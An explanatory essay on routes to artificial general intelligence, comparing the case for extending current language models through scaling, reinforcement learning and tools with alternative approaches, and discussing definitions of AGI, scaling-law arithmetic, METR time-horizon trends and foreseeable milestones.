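# Routes to general AI: extending current models compared with other approaches, and which milestones can be foreseen

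## What counts as general AI, as a route to it and as a milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Earlier AI systems each did only one job, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build AGI. Most of them expect to get there by extending the large language models (LLMs) they already sell. These are neural networks that first learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Other researchers think LLMs lack something essential. They favor AI that learns how the physical world behaves, AI that keeps learning from its own experience, a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, or a working copy of the brain.

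Each of these is a route, meaning a line of technical development together with the claim that following it leads to AGI. A roadmap is a route written out as an ordered list of checkable achievements, called milestones. People who argue about routes often turn out to disagree about what AGI is, or about what counts as the same kind of model.

### Definitions of AGI

In early 2026, RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviewed the state of AGI forecasting. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as systems capable of "performing most economically valuable work at or above human level" in many domains. Read literally, this includes physical work such as roofing, which many people who forecast AGI do not intend. The definition becomes usable if it is limited to cognitive work, so that AGI means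 an AI system that does most such work at or above human level across a wide range of fields.

The terms "most" and "human level" are still imprecise. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had made clear whether "most professions" meant a majority of all professions or the professions in which most people work.

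Stricter definitions drop the word "most". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two of them. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when the same holds for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

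The two ought to come to nearly the same thing. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation is left over. Yet the combined forecast gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A change of wording moved the finishing line by 69 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The respondents who got the occupations question had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have made them more cautious, and some may have pictured physical work or actual adoption in spite of the instructions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as something that requires economic deployment, which is exactly what the question told people to leave out. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and its authors checked it; this slip survived.)

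Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Under Legg's proposed adversarial test for AGI, a system must first pass all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its internals then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system passes only if they find none.

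Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, favours a much harder test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes an "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity. Almost no human would pass, and a system could satisfy Legg's minimal definition yet fall far short of this.

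Sarma and colleagues list more targets. One compares AI with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another scores AI on ten mental abilities taken from psychology, and in 2025 GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Others require AI to set its own goals, automate AI research, do original science, or change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

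What counts as AGI matters in practice because some people now say it is here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition. It also lists OpenAI's scores for Astra, which were 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Whether a system with these scores can do "most cognitive work" depends on how one counts the work.

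### Milestones

A milestone is a stated, checkable achievement that followers of a route expect to reach on the way to general AI. Legg explained why milestones are useful in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that AGI is about generality, and that something specific is much easier to measure because one can build a test around it.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have to write criteria for "AGI" that somebody can verify, and these criteria are narrower than the general idea and so easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys. Other milestones are harder to verify. Grace and colleagues call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. It is sensible to ask experts about feasibility in this sense, but nobody can observe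 it until a laboratory tries to build the system.

A milestone should also specify the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out the goal for itself. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast that a model would "solve ARC-AGI-3" in 2026 would have been right or wrong depending on whether the adapter was used. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect result would not prove AGI.

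Finally, a milestone has to specify a stage. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then spreads into widely used products, and then has measurable effects on the economy or national security. American factories, for example, saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they adopted it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

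### How current models are made

Nearly all leading LLMs are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every token with the tokens before it, weights each pair by how well they match, and adds information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. For example, the numbers for "it" can come to include the information that "it" refers to a dog mentioned two sentences earlier. The layer then passes each token's numbers separately through a small network. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

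Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. At each position in an enormous body of text, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data, and the method can use a large part of the public internet. The average penalty is the prediction error in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate this error to a model's size, data and computing power.

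A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the LLM with reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error guided by a reward, using the second model's score as the reward.

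RL with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. For example, a test suite runs the model's code, or a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of its proof. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. This can continue for millions of attempts without human involvement, but only in fields where such a check exists. According to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), these later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

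After that, the parameters are usually frozen. The model can still perform better in use if it is given search tools, programs it can run, more computing time to write out intermediate steps, and "memory" in the form of stored notes that software places back into its input. These notes don't change the parameters, though they can make a model look as if it learns on the job. For this reason, many researchers still count continual learning, which is lasting learning from new experience after deployment, as a missing ability.

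### Extension or new paradigm

An extension keeps the current architecture and training methods and adds scale, data, training tasks, tools or memory. A new paradigm changes the architecture or the learning method so much that existing trends no longer apply.

- **Architecture:** is the network still the same design?
- **Training signal:** does the penalty or reward still come from predicted data, human preferences or automatic checks?
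- **Trends:** do curves fitted to earlier systems describe how well the new one performs?

For forecasting, the trend test matters most. Genewein and colleagues discuss four pathways from AGI to superintelligence and note that forecasters can fit a model to past data only for scaling. The same reasoning applies to routes to AGI. In some cases, the tests give conflicting answers.

| Case | Same architecture? | Same training signal? | Do existing trends describe it? |
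|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models of 2024 | Yes | Yes by today's standard, doubtful by that of 2022 | Broad trends yes, pretraining laws no |
| Transformer that learns from video | Yes | Yes, if it predicts the next piece of video | The shape of the curve, not its numbers |
| LLM with a proof checker | Yes, if the checker stays outside the network | Yes | Mostly |
| Successor that an LLM designs | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Nobody can know beforehand |

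OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, came out in September 2024. Such models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and RL on checkable problems makes those chains more useful. Developers had already used RL with human preferences, but rewards from checkable problems were largely new to LLMs at that scale. The scaling laws for pretraining did not describe the resulting progress, because performance now also rose with the time a model spent on a question. The time horizon, a coarser measure tracked by the AI testing group METR, described it better. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace recently. Reasoning models therefore count as an extension of current models,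 but someone applying the tests in 2022 could reasonably have been unsure.

A transformer that learns to predict video passes the architecture test, and its training signal is still prediction. Power laws like those for text can fit its errors, but researchers have to measure the constants again, and the curves for text do not show what the video model will be able to do. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of LLMs, proposes a system that observes the world and predicts abstract summaries of it instead of the raw data. That system could use the same videos and even a transformer, but it would fail the signal test because of what it predicts.

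Whether adding a proof checker to an LLM changes the architecture depends on the checker's role. If the model calls it as a tool, or if it supplies rewards in training, the model is still an ordinary LLM. The architecture would change if the symbolic part did the reasoning itself, inside the system, and the network only fed it suggestions. Sarma and colleagues associate "better integration of symbolic reasoning with neural networks" with those who expect a paradigm shift. People who expect a paradigm shift and people who expect current models to be extended can therefore both claim the same product as evidence.

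A successor designed by an LLM is the hardest case to classify, because what it is and how it was developed can suggest different answers. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Suppose a later model goes further and invents a network that is not a transformer and learns by a new rule. The tests classify an invention by what it is, so this one would count as a new paradigm. But a company that had bet on extending LLMs would feel vindicated, because extending them produced the new paradigm. It is cleaner to record what the successor is separately from who or what invented it.

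In several places the line is a matter of convention. It depends partly on the starting date. "Current methods" in 2026 include methods that were new in 2022, so the claim that current methods will suffice gets easier to defend each year. It also depends on how much of a network one may replace. Many recent models send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, and people still call them transformers. Replacing attention altogether, as the Mamba design does, would fail the architecture test, yet Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba among "evolutions" of the present paradigm. They call an approach an evolution if a large, active community is working on it with frontier-scale models, and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely novel architectures or training procedures. World models, which are internal models that predict what will happen next, appear on both of their lists,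 as a direction of current research and, in an explicit form, as a possible shift.

### How earlier authors sorted the routes

Connell and Livingston (2007), in *Four Paths to AI*, written for the first AGI conference in 2008, sorted approaches by the style of their argument. In "silver bullet" arguments, AI needs one missing mechanism, such as a better logic or a body. In "core values" arguments, it needs the right central principle, such as emotion or self-awareness. In "emergence" arguments, it needs more of something it already has, such as facts, speed or experience, and in "emulation" arguments, it should copy a working example from nature. LLMs fit two of these categories, because Connell and Livingston filed neural networks under emulation, but the case for scaling them up is a pure emergence argument. Connell and Livingston also asked whether anyone pursuing emergence could tell,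 from steady gains as resources grow, that performance would not level off too low, and people now ask LLM developers the same question.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), gave a different list in an article for The Conversation: borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, using brute computing force, scanning and emulating a brain, and first making humans cleverer. His example of brute force was genetic algorithms, and he did not mention language models. By 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which tried to turn the routes into a probability model, was counting current deep learning, including language models, with business-as-usual improvements as one of six methods. The others were evolutionary algorithms, statistical-symbolic hybrids, designs from cognitive science, brain emulation, and "neuromorphic" systems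 that borrow the brain's low-level parts. The project also had a catch-all for methods nobody has proposed yet.

### The two positions

Five years later, forecasters were defining their positions by their view of this method, which had earlier been one of six. Sarma and colleagues identify two positions on whether it will be enough, which they call "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

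People who hold the "continuation and sufficiency" position expect current methods, with incremental improvements, to lead to AGI. They argue that scaling laws have held across several orders of magnitude and that there is no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. They also argue that synthetic data and better training can make up for a shortage of human text, and that the breadth of what the models can do suggests they are learning something general. People who hold the "plateau and insufficiency" view expect current methods to stall or fall short. Some of them expect a few targeted innovations to close the gap. Others think the systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning, and that fluent language does not prove understanding. In the strongest version of this view, current models cannot even invent the architecture that would replace them, so people will have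 to.

These positions combine two separate questions, whether prediction error will keep falling and whether that leads to AGI. The error could fall for another decade and the models might still lack an ability that better prediction doesn't produce.

Sarma and colleagues also describe three types of forecaster. Scaling maximalists, such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expect current architectures to lead to AGI by about the early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates, such as LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, expect AGI to require something more and take longer, and some don't expect it until the 2050s or beyond. Economic skeptics may agree with either group about the technology but doubt that it will change the economy quickly.

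The maximalists and the milder paradigm shift advocates differ less than their names suggest. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe, as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI, but they describe much of what is missing, including continual learning and far longer working memory, as evolutions of that recipe. They could fit either camp in RAND's typology. The disagreement with people who think deep learning itself has a ceiling is more fundamental and would remain however the terms were defined.

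Sarma and colleagues expect the most telling evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the important question is whether these models can handle tasks unlike anything in their training, cause and effect, and long chains of dependent steps. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to design a test that reliably separates real generalisation from very sophisticated interpolation between known examples.

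## The argument that extending current models is enough

People who expect current models to lead to AGI rarely write the whole argument down. Taken apart, it has four premises:

1. Effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, will keep growing.
2. More effective compute lowers a model's prediction error.
3. Lower error, together with more RL, lets models do longer and harder tasks.
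4. The abilities gained this way add up to AGI, with tools, memory and new training tasks filling the gaps.

The evidence gets thinner from the top of the list to the bottom.

### Growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates. The computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

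The algorithmic factor is the least reliable of the three. Researchers measure it by asking how much less computing power they would need today to match an older system, such as AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. A saving on an old result may not lead to a new one, and multiplying the factors assumes that the savings carry over to the largest models. The size of the factor is also uncertain, and a newer estimate of 6 would raise the product to 22.5. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past gains to many small changes that added up. Large research staffs can keep producing such changes, which supports the case for continued growth.

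Spending is the factor most certain to slow down. At 2.5 times a year, it would grow almost a hundredfold in five years, so a company that spends $10 billion on hardware this year would by then be spending nearly $1 trillion a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, or about 1,800-fold in five years instead of 100,000-fold. Even that may be too high, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need computing power.

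Electricity supply and chip production limit how much computing power money can buy. In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that these would be the tightest limits up to 2030. They still expected a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations to be possible by then, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used.

The supply of human text is harder to expand than the supply of hardware. Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Models can write more text, but training a new model on that text can make it worse than its predecessor. RL is a more promising source of data. Models generate the data themselves by attempting tasks in software, in simulations or in the real world, and Genewein and colleagues think this may overcome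 the shortage fairly smoothly. It works best where a program can grade the attempt.

Sarma and colleagues consider compute trends one of the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics. That seems right for the next few years, but beyond about 2030 it depends on whether investors keep increasing their spending on a scale with few precedents.

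### From compute to prediction error

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as the models, their data and their computing power grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for that curve in 2022, in the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the prediction error, the average penalty of −log *p* per token on text the model has not seen.
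- E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because the writer could have continued the text in more than one way.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A and B set the size of the two removable parts of the error, and a and b set how fast each part shrinks as N or D grows.

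The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published did not fit their own data well. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in the paper, refitted the formula, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D). With the corrected constants, A/N^a is 0.0815 and B/D^b is 0.0752. Adding E gives an error of 1.9739. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs about a hundred times as much.

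| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Removable error | Total error (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.1567 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.0690 | 1.8862 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.0304 | 1.8476 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the error by 0.088 and the second by only 0.039. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token therefore rises from 13.9 percent to 15.2 percent and then to 15.8 percent. It can never pass 16.2 percent, however large the model. The largest model in the table would need nearly half of all the human text that Villalobos and colleagues think is usable.

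These figures are based on the text and methods of 2022, and even the model in the first row is larger than those used to fit the curve. Simple power laws also break down in some cases. Still, the general shape has held up well, and the second premise is probably the least disputed of the four. Critics of LLMs can accept it because it concerns only how well models predict text.

The diminishing return seems to weaken the argument, but how much depends on how far each reduction in error improves ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. The formula does not show which is closer to the truth, and researchers disagree about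 whether task performance can be predicted from prediction error.

### From lower error to longer tasks

Small reductions in error might greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task has many steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of getting through about 69 of them. Halving the mistake rate to 0.5 percent doubles that length to about 138 steps. This is only an illustration, since a mistake on a step is not the same as an error in predicting a token, and a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes. RL acts on task success more directly than training on token prediction does, because it rewards attempts that succeed.

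METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure it, METR's staff first pay people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the successful ones take. They then give the same tasks to each model and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In the notation of METR (2026), the curve implies that a model's chance of success on a task of length t is

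1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The length that the model completes 80 percent of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a horizon of 12 hours, this is 3 hours if β is 1 and only 45 minutes if β is 0.5. A horizon of a day and a half of work can therefore go with reliable performance on much shorter tasks.

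GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, and o3 reached nearly two hours soon afterwards. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, but the pace varied. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of RL might produce a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, and that year's much larger training runs brought no sudden jump either.

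The faster pace has continued since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, as effective compute is estimated to do. The match may be a coincidence, since RL has changed a lot over the same years.

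These numbers are uncertain because long tasks are scarce and it is expensive to time people who could do them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure and says that the task set was nearly saturated. METR added much longer tasks in November, but it is still difficult to time people on week-long projects.

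Equal ratios on the chart may not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the older part of the trend more than the recent part, because the best models had passed that range by early 2025. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has equal units, as temperature does when each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. If so, "exponential improvement" describes the chart, and the underlying ability could be growing faster or slower.

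The tasks are also unusually tidy. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that they cover only programming and AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that no model had passed 30 percent on the messiest half of the tasks. Models have improved since those measurements, but real jobs are messier than the tests.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the company's research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of training-run checks but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. This suggests that agents have an even chance of success on tasks that take a few hours inside OpenAI, compared with tasks that take about a week in METR's tests.

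At higher reliability the gap is far wider. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with horizons estimated from an index that merges many benchmarks. For the same models at 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Some of this gap must come from the comparison itself, because the index is not METR's own measurement and some of the tasks that staff give an agent may be impossible. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is too short to establish a slower trend, but the result gives reason to doubt that horizons in companies' everyday work double whenever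 they double on METR's chart.

The third premise has support besides the time horizon. Among other recent results, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. These are harder tasks, and models built by extending earlier ones did them. In each case, a proof checker or a test suite could verify the work.

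### From longer tasks to general ability

Even if the trend continues until models can finish year-long software projects, they would amount to AGI only if they, or later models built in the same way, could also do most other cognitive work. That includes choosing a research direction, running a negotiation, or judging whether an argument is good. The fourth premise matters most because a critic can accept the first three and still deny this. LeCun, for example, can reject the argument without disputing the data on METR's chart.

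A trend line cannot establish this premise. Researchers choose test tasks partly because they can score them, and more results on the same kinds of task don't show whether success carries over to the tasks they left out. A trend also can't show whether a model has an ability that no test requires. For example, if a model cannot learn lastingly from experience, but every test starts it afresh, its scores could rise to the maximum without anyone noticing the lack.

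METR's November update partly tested the omitted tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely cause is the training method, since RL is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm.

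Defenders can treat this as a delay. Models might learn judgement from people's ratings, from other models that grade them, or from simulations with quick consequences. Skills learned on checkable work might also transfer without further training. For example, careful reasoning learned on mathematics problems might help with a legal argument. Critics see a lasting limit, because a model trained against an unreliable judge learns to get high ratings from that judge, whether or not its work is good. METR's new tasks could help to decide between these views once several generations of models have attempted them, since one round of results shows current performance but not the rate of improvement.

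The best evidence for the fourth premise is that developers have already closed many gaps this way. Search tools supply facts that a model never learned, and programs do exact arithmetic for it. Stored notes let it resume a project after its working memory has filled up. When models were weak at a kind of work, such as operating a computer, developers trained them in practice environments that rewarded success. The reasoning models of 2024 needed no new architecture to improve at multi-step reasoning, which had until then looked like a deep weakness. People who said a particular task was out of reach for LLMs have often been wrong, so it is reasonable to expect some of today's gaps to close too.

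Expecting all the gaps to close is a stronger claim. Most of the gaps that developers have closed are ones for which they could write a test or a reward, so they are not representative of the gaps that remain. Nobody knows how many remain. Genewein and colleagues describe researchers as "frantically working to identify and add the missing ingredients", which suggests that the list of missing ingredients is unfinished.

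Whether extending current models is enough depends partly on the definition of AGI. If developers built a practice environment for every common office task, the resulting system could do "most cognitive work" and so meet the working definition. It might still fail Legg's adversarial test, in which people spend months looking for something ordinary that the system cannot do, and it might need retraining whenever the work changed. The argument is easier to defend under the looser working definition, but also less interesting.

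A theoretical argument also supports the premise. Mathematicians have described an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every environment a computer program could produce. AIXI gives simpler environments more weight, updates those weights as it observes, and plans for the highest expected reward. No other agent earns a higher average reward across these environments when they are weighted in this way. Most of what AIXI does is predict, and pretraining improves prediction. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that training a huge network to predict varied data, then adding planning, roughly approximates this ideal. On this view, there is no known theoretical barrier to reaching general AI this way.

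However, AIXI cannot be computed, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each modest gain. The theory is therefore compatible with AGI arriving in three years or three hundred. Genewein and colleagues themselves say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

### Where the view came from

In 2016, when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, Paul Christiano published an essay about "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without any new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce what a person does in a moment's thought. Simple mechanisms for memory and attention might then extend this to longer thinking, and some form of reinforcement learning might train the whole system. The essay already contained the fourth premise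 of today's argument, before anyone had a system to test it on. Christiano wanted to show that if AGI might come from known methods, safety researchers could start studying those methods at once.

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building human knowledge into their programs, and each time general methods that used more computing power overtook these programs. Sutton singled out two of these methods, search and learning. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every serious field, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. The lesson supports methods that turn computing power into ability. People often cite the essay as a case for larger language models,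 but it leaves open whether next-token prediction is the best such method. Sutton now thinks it isn't, and prefers systems that learn from their own experience.

The "scaling hypothesis" grew out of the results of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its input. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that larger models would continue to gain abilities, because once a network has learned the easy patterns in its data, such as spelling and grammar, it can reduce its error further only by learning something closer to reasoning. For instance, following the steps of a proof helps it predict the last line. On this hypothesis, general ability comes from prediction alone, if the network is large enough and the data varied enough.

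The argument now also relies heavily on RL, computing time spent on each question, and tools, none of which appears in the formula for prediction error. This makes it more plausible, because it no longer depends on reducing that error by the last few hundredths. It is also harder to test, because almost any improvement now counts as extending current models.

### Its present defenders

Not all company leaders who pursue this route claim that it will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes a recent interview in which Hassabis said that existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation. He also gave about a 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, so he is close to evenly divided on the fourth premise, although the laboratory he heads is spending heavily on the first. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder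 of OpenAI and once among the strongest advocates of scaling, now calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field is back in an age of research.

OpenAI is more confident. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But its hiring suggests some caution. According to Transformer, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

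Some defenders argue only that LLMs may reach general AI before an alternative is ready, because they have an enormous lead in money, data and engineering, even if other approaches could be better in the long run. This weaker claim may be easier to support. Extended models might also produce any missing idea, since AI already does part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution. Neither claim requires current methods to be sufficient by themselves.

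### Milestones on this route

OpenAI has named two milestones in advance. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no required success rate. Because the success rate on tasks of two to four hours is 46 percent, an outsider could reasonably dispute OpenAI's claim. The second milestone, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

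Extending the trend in time horizon gives further milestones. If models reached tasks of a working week in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, then with a doubling time of 3.6 months they would reach tasks of a working month in spring 2027 and a working year in spring 2028. At the older rate of seven months, the dates would be late 2027 and about the end of 2029. Sarma and colleagues suggest two related events that should make governments revise their plans: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Inputs are even easier to predict. If present growth continues, effective compute should be about a thousand times today's by the end of the decade, although nobody can tell from that figure what the models will be able to do.

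The fourth premise has few milestones of this kind. The schedule gives no date by which a model should be able to learn lasting lessons from a year on the job, or design an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use. No value of L in the scaling formula corresponds to AGI, and no horizon on METR's chart marks the point at which a model that specialises in software can do general work. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An automated researcher would presumably have to take over some of that judgement, but the 2028 milestone includes no test for it.

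## Abilities that current models are said to lack

People who doubt that extending current models will be enough usually argue as follows:

1. AGI needs a certain ability.
2. Current models lack it.
3. Extending current models cannot supply it.

Critics name different abilities that they say current models lack. Some point to having an internal model of the physical world, retaining what is learned after deployment, or coming up with new ideas, each of which is the focus of an alternative route. Others point to abilities that are not the focus of any single route, such as solving unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples, or judging work that has no answer key.

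### The claim that extension cannot help

Whether AGI needs an ability depends mostly on the definition of AGI, and testers can usually find out whether a current model has the ability. It is much harder to show that extending current models cannot produce it, because that claim is about models nobody has built. A low test score is weak evidence for the claim, since models have scored low on many tests shortly before passing them.

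An early example is the Winograd schema challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. In one question, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar does not determine the answer, so Levesque expected a machine to need knowledge about objects and some ability to reason with it. By 2019 the best language models answered about 90 percent of such questions correctly. Either they had picked up some common sense from text, or the questions had never required it. Critics who preferred the second explanation could still hold that the models lacked common sense, but they could no longer use the test as evidence.

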